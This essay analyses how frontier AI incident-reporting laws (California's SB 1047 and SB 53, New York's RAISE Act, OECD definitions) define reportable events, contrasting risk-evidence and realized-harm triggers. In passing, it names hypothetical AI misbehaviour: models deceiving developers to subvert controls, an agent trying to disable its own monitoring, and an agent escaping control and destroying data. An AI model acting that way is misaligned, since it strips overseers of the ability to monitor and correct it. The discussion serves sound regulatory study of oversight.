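# Evidence of increased risk versus realized harm in definitions of frontier AI incidents

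## Incidents, hazards and the duty to report

Incident reporting means telling an authority when a dangerous technology has failed or nearly failed. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have done it for decades, and legislators now require it of some companies that build AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, with such a mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford to train. California's law and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.

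A law of this kind has to define which events a developer must report, and the hard part is deciding whether harm must already have occurred. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other machines, train away its refusals and use it where the developer cannot monitor it, even though no one has yet been harmed. The developer probably has to report the theft if the law covers evidence that catastrophe has become more likely, but if the law requires deaths, injuries or damage, the developer can stay silent until someone uses the model to cause them, and perhaps for some time afterwards.

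A definition's trigger is the condition that makes an event a reportable incident. A risk-evidence trigger applies when an event shows that serious harm is more likely, whether or not the event has hurt anyone. A realized-harm trigger applies only once harm of a stated kind has occurred. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarizes a closed session of 36 experts in London, makes nearly the same distinction between "concern-centered" and "damage-centered" definitions. Concern-centered definitions cover near misses and hazards as well as harm.

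### What the reports are for

Drafters should choose a trigger based on what the reports are for. Reports can be used to warn people of a danger that is still growing, teach engineers how systems fail, and help a regulator hold a company responsible.

A trigger based on evidence of risk makes the most obvious sense when the purpose of reporting is to warn others. In *Message Incoming*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked what a laboratory would do if it found that its model had a novel dangerous capability or a security vulnerability. It might tell the public, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. They proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub so that agencies could find the worst risks before widespread harm occurred. A warning becomes less useful with each day of delay. If a developer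 reports stolen weights at once, other laboratories can look for the same intruder in their own systems and security agencies can start searching for the file. Reports of realized harm also warn people who might suffer the same injury next, which is good enough where injuries are small and frequent.

Harmful incidents alone provide too little evidence to learn from. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A hospital that studied only deaths would ignore almost all its evidence. Whether AI failures occur in similar proportions is unknown, and Wei and Heim make the point only conditionally. But a drafter who wants to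 learn from incidents will set a low threshold for reporting and care more about the detail in a report than its speed. If the threshold is too low, the recipient will get more reports of doubtful use than it can handle.

Accountability, by contrast, favors a focus on realized harm, because officials need proof to impose a penalty, and a death or a wrecked network is easier to prove than a change in a probability. In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, for example, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. Wei and Heim found agreement in the literature that companies and workers should not suffer for reporting their own near misses, because these caused no harm. Mandatory reporting can change behavior. A 2023 study by Kesari, which they cite, examined laws under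 which companies must tell the state attorney general about cybersecurity incidents. It found that these laws cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because firms took more care.

Accountability does not always require harm. The police fine people for speeding on empty roads, and a state could likewise penalize a developer for leaving its weights on a badly guarded server, regardless of what a thief did with them. But the penalty would be for breaching a duty to secure the weights, and the state could specify that duty without asking anyone to estimate how much the risk of catastrophe had risen.

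Wei and Heim say that one system can serve both learning and accountability in theory, but that such systems are rare in practice, since a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report its mistakes voluntarily. American aviation separates the two purposes. The Federal Aviation Administration, the airline regulator, handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which has no such role. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

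The Future Society recommends a similar division for AI, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. This would make it optional to report much of what a risk-evidence trigger would cover, and the record of voluntary schemes outside aviation is not encouraging. When the railroad regulator set up a program on the aviation model, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 American railroads took part. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. The serious disagreement is therefore over whether to make reporting compulsory, since people can agree that near misses are well worth collecting and still oppose a legal duty to report them.

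### Incident, hazard, near miss, precursor

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose papers many national regulators draw on. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

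- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition with one change. In place of "leads to" stand the words "could plausibly lead to".

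Both definitions are broad, counting misuse as use, psychological harm as harm to health, and a company's financial loss as harm to property. Further categories cover more severe events. A serious AI incident involves death or comparably serious harm, and a serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to such an incident. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious.

The paper labels all these definitions "draft", but the OECD does not seem to have changed them since. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reprinted the two main definitions without any change of substance. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which explains how the organization sorts news stories about AI, still included them in September 2025. The sorting method shows that the boundary between incidents and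 hazards can be unclear. Language models classify each event and then each article about it, and the majority classification of the articles decides the event's final label. If two out of three articles read like accounts of a hazard, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard.

On the natural reading, the theft of the model is a hazard rather than an incident, and a serious one if the model is sufficiently capable. The developer has lost something valuable, and the definition of an incident covers both property and intellectual property. But the loss must come from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and a person who copies a file is not developing the system, using it or causing it to malfunction in any ordinary sense. If an AI agent had stolen the model, the same loss would look much more like an incident. A harm-based definition can therefore include or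 exclude the theft for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

The term "near miss" causes more confusion than the other three. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim class them as incidents, and use "hazard" only for a system flaw that has not yet met the conditions in which it could do damage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, also counts near-harm events as incidents. A statute that uses "incident" without defining it could therefore either include or exclude near misses.

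Weak access controls on the developer's server are a hazard, meaning an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. The theft of the model's weights is a precursor, an event on a causal path that could lead to catastrophe. Suppose the thief then uses the model to attack a hospital's network, and the attack fails only because the hospital had taken its systems down for maintenance that night. That is a near miss, an event that would have caused harm had circumstances differed slightly. If the attack succeeds, it is an incident in the OECD's sense. The theft itself was not a near miss, because much more had to go wrong before anyone could be hurt. A precursor many steps from disaster can still matter a great deal if few of the remaining steps are hard.

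A hazard also differs from evidence of increased risk. The weak access controls may have existed for two years with the whole security team's knowledge. They are a hazard throughout, but while nothing changes, they give nobody a reason to revise a risk estimate. A risk-evidence trigger requires an event or discovery that gives someone a reason to do so.

### The parts of a reporting rule

A hypothetical reporting rule requires a developer to tell the state attorney general within three days if it reasonably believes that an intruder has copied its model's weights, in circumstances that make mass casualties more likely. The rule has five elements: the kind of event (the copying of weights), the test of consequence (mass casualties have become more likely), the standard of proof (reasonable belief), the deadline (three days) and the recipient (the attorney general). If the test of consequence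 were instead that someone has died as a result, and the other elements stayed the same, the rule would have a realized-harm trigger rather than a risk-evidence trigger.

Wei and Heim distinguish safety incidents, in which an AI system endangers people outside it, from security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the system, and they exclude the latter from their study. However, a security incident such as the theft of model weights may lead to a safety incident. A careless exemption here can make a reporting rule ineffective. Some American states excused companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that required companies to report those breaches, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

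The argument over triggers is about the second element, but the third, the standard of proof, gets less attention and often determines what a rule does in practice. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven dimensions, which include the type of incident and how far the risk has materialized, but not the standard of proof. That standard varies widely. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and unverified claims, while New York's 2025 RAISE text, which an amendment replaced before it took effect, would have required "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

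In the theft example, the developer may at first have only a log showing a very large encrypted transfer out of the server that held the weights. Under a reasonable-belief standard, the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the log may be sufficient. If the law requires proof that the weights were in the transfer, the developer can investigate for months without having to report. Harm can be just as uncertain. When a hospital's systems fail, an attacker may or may not have used the model. The Future Society points out that firms that deploy AI see real-world effects that developers don't, while developers understand the model's behavior better, and that confidentiality clauses often keep each side from seeing the other's data. A developer could therefore wait a long time for proof. A realized-harm trigger with a low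 standard of proof may thus produce an earlier report than a risk-evidence trigger with a high one.

Deadlines also depend on the standard, because a three-day reporting period starts only if an event meets it. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe AI incidents, it may be appropriate for the developer to file a short first report and complete it later. The EU AI Act allows this.

A state attorney general who receives a report can sue the developer but is badly placed to find a stolen file. Croxton and colleagues chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology for their hub partly because it has no enforcement role and companies already work with it. The Future Society, by contrast, describes the lack of enforcement powers as a problem for the government institutes that best understand frontier models, and says the regulators that have those powers lack the expertise.

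The second element can take forms other than these two triggers. A legislature can require a report of every theft of weights, whether or not it raises risk or hurts anyone. It can also list particular model behaviors or violations of a required procedure. A single definition can contain both triggers, as the one in California's SB 53 does, whereas the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is based on realized harm. A drafter might require evidence of increased risk when a model has deceived its developer, but a death or an injury when an outsider has stolen the weights. Under that definition, the developer in the example would still have nothing to report.

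## How the American frontier laws moved from risk to harm

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York rewrote the definition of a reportable AI incident several times. The first versions required developers to report certain events if they showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. The final laws require developers to report most such events only if they have caused harm, but evidence of increased risk is still enough when a model deceives its developer.

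The table shows the words that decide whether an event is reportable, along with the deadlines and maximum penalties.

| Text | What makes an event reportable | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | A listed event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
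| 2025 RAISE text, New York (signed December 2025) | A "known incidence of critical harm", or one of four kinds of event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, California, as of early July 2025 | Any unauthorized access to weights; any deception that subverts the developer's controls; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death, injury or financial damage | 15 days | Not yet specified |
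| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | Unauthorized access to weights or loss of control, if it leads to "death or bodily injury"; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million |
| Amended RAISE Act, New York (signed March 2026) | The same as SB 53 as enacted | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |

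### The risk-based texts

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any listed incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. If the theft of a model's weights met this test, the developer would have had to report it whether or not it had harmed anyone.

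SB 1047's penalties were closer to a harm-based rule. In *SB 53* (2025), its July analysis of the successor bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes that the penalties applied if a model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that hid an incident involving no such harm or risk might therefore have broken the law without facing a fine, though the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction or damages.

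Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The passages of his veto message that the committee reprints do not mention incident reporting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

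New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In the final print, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a safety incident was either a "known incidence of critical harm" or an event of one of four kinds that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model behaves autonomously in a way that no user requested;
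- the model's weights escape, or someone steals, misappropriates, maliciously uses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorized access to them;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically, including those that limit people's ability to modify the model;
- someone uses the model without authorization.

Without the condition about risk, this list would have been far too broad. An employee who lends a friend the password to a company account has probably allowed an unauthorized use of a frontier model, and AI agents often take steps that no user asked for. New York's condition differed slightly from the one in California's SB 1047, which required the incident itself to increase the risk. In New York, the incident only had to provide evidence of an increase.

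The clause about known critical harm was a late addition. The earlier "A" print, which the New York State Senate has published online, contains only the four kinds of event and the condition about risk. Under that print, a developer whose model had helped to kill 100 people would have had to fit the event into one of the four kinds and explain why the deaths were evidence of increased risk. The final "B" print added the clause, so the 2025 RAISE text had one trigger for realized harm and another for evidence of increased risk. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* includes the new clause in its summary of the bill.

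The B print also narrowed the definition of critical harm, and so the kind of risk an incident had to reveal. The A print counted a model's criminal conduct if the model acted with "limited" human intervention, while the B print required that there be no meaningful intervention. For misuse by other people, it was originally enough that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The final version required those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse to be both foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

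The duty to report applied to large developers, those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. They had to notify both the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million match what SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a model that cost $100 million to train. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives 19 December 2025 as the date of enactment.

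### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was narrower than SB 1047 and relied mainly on disclosure. In early July 2025 it listed four kinds of critical safety incident that developers would have to report, two of which required neither harm nor evidence of risk. One was unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized copying or modification of them. The other was a model using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The remaining two were harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that caused death, injury, financial loss or property damage.

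The committee's July analysis says that SB 53 and the RAISE Act define critical incidents similarly. In fact the drafters had dealt with the problem of breadth in opposite ways. New York's list was broad, and the developer had to judge whether each event was evidence of increased risk. California's list was shorter, and anything on it was reportable. A developer with stolen weights could have filed its report in California without estimating the probability of anything. (The committee seems to have been working from an old print of the New York bill. It calls independent audits arguably the most significant difference between the two, but the B print did not require any.)

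By 5 September, legislators had narrowed the two parts of the definition that had not required harm. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft, became reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Deception became reportable only if it occurred in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The enacted text also narrows the clause on loss of control, which no longer covers damage to money or property. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone. The July text would have required a report, but the enacted text probably does not. The loss-of-control clause now requires death or bodily injury, and the damage does not exceed the $1 billion threshold in the clause on catastrophic risk.

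The words of that last limb, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", stayed the same, but the definition of catastrophic risk changed underneath them. It became broader in one way, since the threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. In most other ways it became narrower:

- In July, a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack could meet the definition. In September, unless the model had evaded control, it had to carry out the attack itself, with no meaningful human oversight.
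- In July, the harm could arise from a scheme or course of conduct. In September, it had to come from a single incident.
- New exclusions removed risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares no longer counted as damage.

The committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), describes the change to the incident definition as narrowing some categories to events that "actually result in harm". That is accurate for the theft of weights but not for deception, where the new condition concerns risk. The wording most like New York's therefore entered SB 53 as a limit on which deception developers had to report. Before September, the bill required them to report all deception of the relevant kind. Afterwards, it required a report only if the deception also demonstrated something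 about the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 lost another risk-based duty before Newsom signed it at the end of September. At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring a developer to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain of the developer's own capability thresholds, even if no accident or misuse had occurred. The committee's September summary of the bill does not include this duty.

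### New York adopts California's definition

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repealed the 2025 RAISE text and replaced it with a new article. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 8 January 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March. The new article defines a critical safety incident in almost exactly the words of California's law. It drops the phrase "demonstrable evidence" and the list of four kinds of event that were in the 2025 text. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the term "critical safety incident" for events that developers must report.

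The 2025 RAISE text would have required a developer to report a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone if the theft was demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The July version of SB 53 would have required a report even without such evidence. Under the current California and New York laws, such a theft is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or bodily injury.

The amended RAISE Act is broader in some respects than the text it replaced. It lowers the catastrophic threshold from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it adds a separate category for models that evade the control of their developer or user. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including one that has only started to train a frontier model. But the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a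 smaller company that conceals a critical safety incident would violate the act without being liable for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### What the deadlines require

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, and the committee's summary of the duty includes no reasonable-belief standard. A developer in California could therefore argue, while its investigation continues, that it has not yet discovered an incident. The first report can be short in both states. The developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a plain statement and say whether it involved internal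 use of the model. It may amend the report later.

The 12-day difference matters less than it seems, because under three of the four limbs neither period can begin before harm occurs. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer finds out the same day. On 1 September the thief uses the model in an attack that kills someone. In New York the developer has 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believes the theft led to the death, and in California it has 15 days from when it discovers this. Neither rule required a report in the six months between the theft and the death.

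The 24-hour duty does not solve this problem because it has the same limitation. California added it after the committee compared SB 53's 15 days with New York's 72 hours and asked whether an effective response required faster reporting and whether the attorney general was the right person to handle an emergency. As enacted, the duty requires a developer to notify law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it learns that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has the same rule. The full report, which in California now goes to the Office of Emergency Services, is still due within the ordinary period.

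The 24-hour duty applies only if the imminent danger comes from something that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that someone who stole its model intends to attack a hospital tomorrow, the duty does not apply, even though people may be about to die, because the theft has not yet killed or injured anyone. The duty can apply before any harm if a model has deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the other parts of the definition, it applies only after harm has occurred, so it can only help to prevent further harm. That may still be worth a great deal if the first death is the start of a larger attack.

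The committee does not seem to have noticed how narrow this definition is. It illustrates the 24-hour notice with a developer that detects its model helped create a bioweapon. On a plain reading, that discovery fits none of the definition's four parts unless the weapon has harmed someone or the model deceived its developer in the required way. A responsible company would surely call the police anyway, but this definition would not require it to.

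### Why legislators narrowed the definition

The record contains little explanation for the change. The committee's September analysis states that the amendments as a whole were made "to address opposition concerns". The incident definition was one of many changes, which included the removal of mandatory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list of amendments does not identify who had objected to the July definition or why.

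The analysis records where companies and trade groups stood on the bill as a whole. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments appeared only late the previous week. These positions don't establish that any particular company asked for the requirement of death or injury.

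A company might have wanted the law to require harm because the July text was so broad. It covered any unauthorized access to weights, which could include an employee who opened the wrong directory, and any deception that subverted monitoring, however trivial its purpose. But the legislature could have excluded those cases by requiring that an incident be serious, without requiring that anyone be hurt, as it did for deception. The reason it treated stolen weights differently is unexplained.

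The reports' stated purpose did not change with the definition. In July and again in September, the committee wrote that the system would allow people to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". SB 53 was supposed to implement the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. That group had also pointed out that government monitoring in other fields brings in reports of near misses and unforeseen hazards. The enacted definition excludes most near misses. Reports under it can still warn of a catastrophe, but in most cases only one that begins with a smaller harm.

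New York's amendment has the same mismatch. According to the legislative findings at the start of the Senate bill, timely reports are essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The findings include no reason for abandoning the 2025 definition. The near-identical wording suggests that New York wanted companies to apply one definition in both states. If so, the uniformity was only partial, since New York kept its own 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief standard.

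### How the rules could change again

The amended RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The office could partly reverse the narrowing, because it may adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act gives examples of such requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident, but does not limit the office to them.

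The office could try to require developers to report stolen weights before anyone has been hurt, without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer would probably reply that the legislature deliberately removed that duty and that an agency cannot restore it. The penalty clause covers documents and incident reports that the act itself requires, so a court would also have to decide whether it covers a report required only by regulation.

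California's agencies have less power to change the definition of an incident. The Department of Technology will make annual recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not on the definition of an incident. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that recognize federal rules as a substitute for the state's own. California's harm requirement will probably stay as it is unless the legislature changes it.

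New York's office can also recognize federal rules. In both states, the federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this route in New York must send the office copies of its federal reports, and a breach of the federal standard then counts as a breach of the state act. A federal rule that also covered dangerous near misses would presumably qualify, since it would be stricter, but a rule limited to mass-casualty events would not, because the state laws require developers to report even a single death from stolen weights. Congress could make equivalence irrelevant by pre-empting the state laws.

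From January 2028, New York's office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that gives anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed and recommends any changes to the act. The office will have some evidence beyond developers' incident reports, because members of the public can report incidents and large developers must send it summaries of their internal risk assessments. It will need that evidence to judge the definition, since a year without incident reports could mean either that nothing dangerous happened or that something did but had not yet hurt anyone.

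## What counts as evidence of increased risk

The risk-evidence trigger in New York's 2025 RAISE text was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final Senate print defines critical harm at length but leaves "demonstrable", "evidence", "increased" and "risk" to their ordinary meanings. The phrase never took effect, but under the current California and New York laws, a model's deception of its developer must similarly demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" to count as an incident. Lawyers at frontier developers therefore still have to decide what such words require.

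### Raising a risk and revealing one

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the theft raises the risk of harm. Other events reveal a risk that already existed. For example, an engineer might discover that a filter against questions about pathogens has never worked, because a colleague misconfigured it when the company released the model two years ago. The discovery doesn't change the danger, but the developer now knows about it. If the engineer then repairs the filter, the risk falls slightly, although the developer has learned that it underestimated the danger for two years.

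California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have made an incident reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. This wording fits events that raise a risk, but not the discovery of an existing danger, because discovering a danger does not increase it. The law firm Covington read the wording the same way on its blog Inside Global Tech, paraphrasing it as "specific events that increase the risk of critical harms". A developer might still have had to report some old failures. If the pathogen filter had worked for a year and then broken, the break would have raised the risk, and the reporting period would have started when the developer learned of it. If the filter had never worked, no event would have raised the risk, unless the release of the model counted as the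 incident.

(The bill's grammar is odd in another way. It refers to the risk of a critical harm occurring "by means of" a theft of weights, a failure of controls or another item on a list, and Covington's paraphrase attaches those words to the harm. On that reading the incident itself could be of any kind, such as the bribery of a guard, as long as it made harm through one of the listed routes more likely.)

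The 2025 RAISE text covers the theft, and also the broken filter if its failure is critical, because an incident only has to provide evidence of an increased risk. The drafters used the alternative wording elsewhere in the same print, which requires developers to describe how they will test whether someone could misuse or modify a model in a way that "would increase the risk of critical harm". Courts often presume that when a legislature varies its wording, it intends a different meaning.

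The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in his commentary on the bill, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, also reads the phrase as covering revealed risks. He takes it to mean that something goes wrong in a way that "makes you more worried about risk". In his sample report, a company says that someone gained unauthorized access to a frontier model and that it is now more worried about future unauthorized access. The intruder may have done nothing with the model, but the break-in shows that the company's security is weaker than it believed. Many events both raise and reveal a risk. A theft, for example, gives the thief one model and shows that the developer may be unable to protect its next one.

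When an AI agent tries to switch off its own monitoring and fails, the model is no more dangerous than it was before, but the developer has learned something about what it will try to do. If reports are meant to give warning, such an attempt is among the most useful things a developer could report, but SB 1047's wording probably excludes it.

A duty to report revealed risks works only if developers look for them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if the reporting duty applies only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum standard. A theft is harder to overlook, though a company with poor logs might miss one.

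### Increased compared with what?

"Increased" implies a comparison, but the 2025 text does not specify the baseline. A developer could compare the risk after an event with its earlier estimate, the risk from its previous model, the risk just before the event, or the risk if the model did not exist.

The choice can decide whether an event is reportable. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases its best model in January through a website, with close monitoring. In February a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model for anyone to download. In May a thief copies the developer's weights.

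| Baseline | Does the theft show an increase? |
|---|---|
| The developer's estimate in January | Yes. The developer assumed that its security would hold, and it now has reason to fear for its next model too. |
| The previous model | Yes. A thief can do more with the new model than with the old one. |
| The moment before the theft | Hardly. The thief could already have downloaded the rival's model. |
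| A world without the developer's model | Hardly, for the same reason. |

Whether the theft of a model raises risk above its level just before the theft depends on which harm the developer counts. If the developer counts only harm from its own model, the theft raises the risk, because the thief may now use that model instead of a rival's. If it counts critical harm from any company's model, the theft changes the risk little, because the thief could already use the rival's model.

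Marginal risk is the difference between a risk and a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that frontier developers choose different baselines, including human performance. Most of this literature is about releasing models, but the same reasoning applies to theft. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The developer in the example could make the same argument about its stolen model.

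The trouble with this defense is that every developer can use it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of dangerous capabilities typically compare a model's help with what people can find on the internet. It considers comparing new models with existing ones instead, but warns that total risk could then grow exponentially. Suppose each new model raises the yearly probability of catastrophe by a tenth of its previous value. Each increase looks negligible, but ten of them raise the probability from 0.1% to about 0.26%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify deploying a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

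A world without the model is a stricter baseline in principle, since it does not rise as models improve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, and then estimates how much language models add. But the paper notes that loss of control has no such baseline. A model cannot escape its developer in a world without such models, so any risk of escape is an increase. This baseline also measures the wrong thing for a reporting rule. It measures how dangerous a model is, and a very dangerous model would be just as far above the baseline on a day when nothing happened.

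Comparison with the previous model has a similar defect, because it misses the risk added when a model is stolen and only control of it changes. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk over time, notes that risk is not an intrinsic property of a model and may change with its deployment conditions.

Legislators have settled part of the baseline problem through their definitions of harm. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than the models it covered. Under the New York State Senate's 2026 bill, which became the amended RAISE Act, catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook with the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. This stops the baseline from drifting, but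 only for information, because the exclusion does not apply to an attack that the model carries out itself. The 2025 RAISE text has no such exclusion, so its baseline is more open.

The most natural baseline for that text is what the developer believed just before it learned of the event, because people ordinarily call something evidence when it gives them a reason to change their minds. On this reading, the newly discovered filter failure counts, and so does the theft in May, even if the thief gained little, because it shows that security is worse than the developer thought.

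### When an event is evidence

On the weakest reading of "evidence", an event only has to change a probability in the right direction. Let H be the hypothesis that critical harm will occur within the next year, and let E be the event that the developer has observed. E is evidence for H if

P(H given E) > P(H).

Philosophers of science call this the Bayesian account of confirmation. An equivalent test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. E is evidence for H when the ratio is above 1.

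The two tests agree because of Bayes' theorem, according to which P(H given E) equals P(H) multiplied by P(E given H) / P(E). The overall probability of the event, P(E), is a weighted average of its probability if H is true and its probability if H is false. P(E given H) is greater than that average exactly when it is the larger of the two. (This assumes that H was neither certain nor impossible to begin with.)

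The likelihood ratio also determines how far the probability moves, since it multiplies the odds. In an invented example, a developer starts with a 0.1% probability of critical harm, or odds of 1 to 999. It then learns that an employee has shared a password and an outsider has used the model without permission, which happens in 55% of years that lead to critical harm and 50% of years that do not. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the odds become 1.1 to 999 and the probability rises to 0.11%. Suppose the developer instead learns that someone has stolen the weights, which happens in 20% of years that lead to critical harm and 2% of years that do not. The ratio is then 10, so the odds become 10 to 999 and the probability rises to about 1%.

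The shared password and the theft both pass the weak test because each raises the probability of harm. Only the theft plausibly shows a "material" increase. Even after the theft, the probability of critical harm is only about 1%. A developer could not justify its silence by arguing that a catastrophe was still improbable, because an event can be evidence of increased risk without making harm likely.

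Likelihood ratios do not distinguish causes from symptoms. Smoke raises the probability of a fire without starting one, and a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring can raise the probability of a catastrophe without contributing to it. The weak reading therefore suits the 2025 RAISE text, which covers risks that an event reveals. SB 1047's wording instead requires comparing the probability of harm after the incident with what it would have been without the incident.

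The strength of evidence also depends on what else the developer knows. Suppose someone steals a model in January, and the developer judges that the theft has hardly affected the risk because it believes the model is harmless. In June, its researchers discover that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The theft now looks like strong evidence of increased risk. The 2025 text referred to an incident that "occurs in such a way that it provides" the evidence, and the developer might argue that the June research provided it, not the theft. But the text also had a reasonable-belief standard, under which the June discovery could well have started the 72-hour reporting period.

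The definition does not specify whose probability matters. A developer that has watched its agents try to disable their monitoring fifty times learns almost nothing from the fifty-first attempt, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, while an official who has never heard of such behavior would learn a great deal. Taken literally, a test based on the developer's own beliefs would excuse it from reporting whatever it had come to expect. Philosophers call a related puzzle the problem of old evidence. If someone is already certain of a fact, learning it again cannot change any of their probabilities, although the fact may still support a theory.

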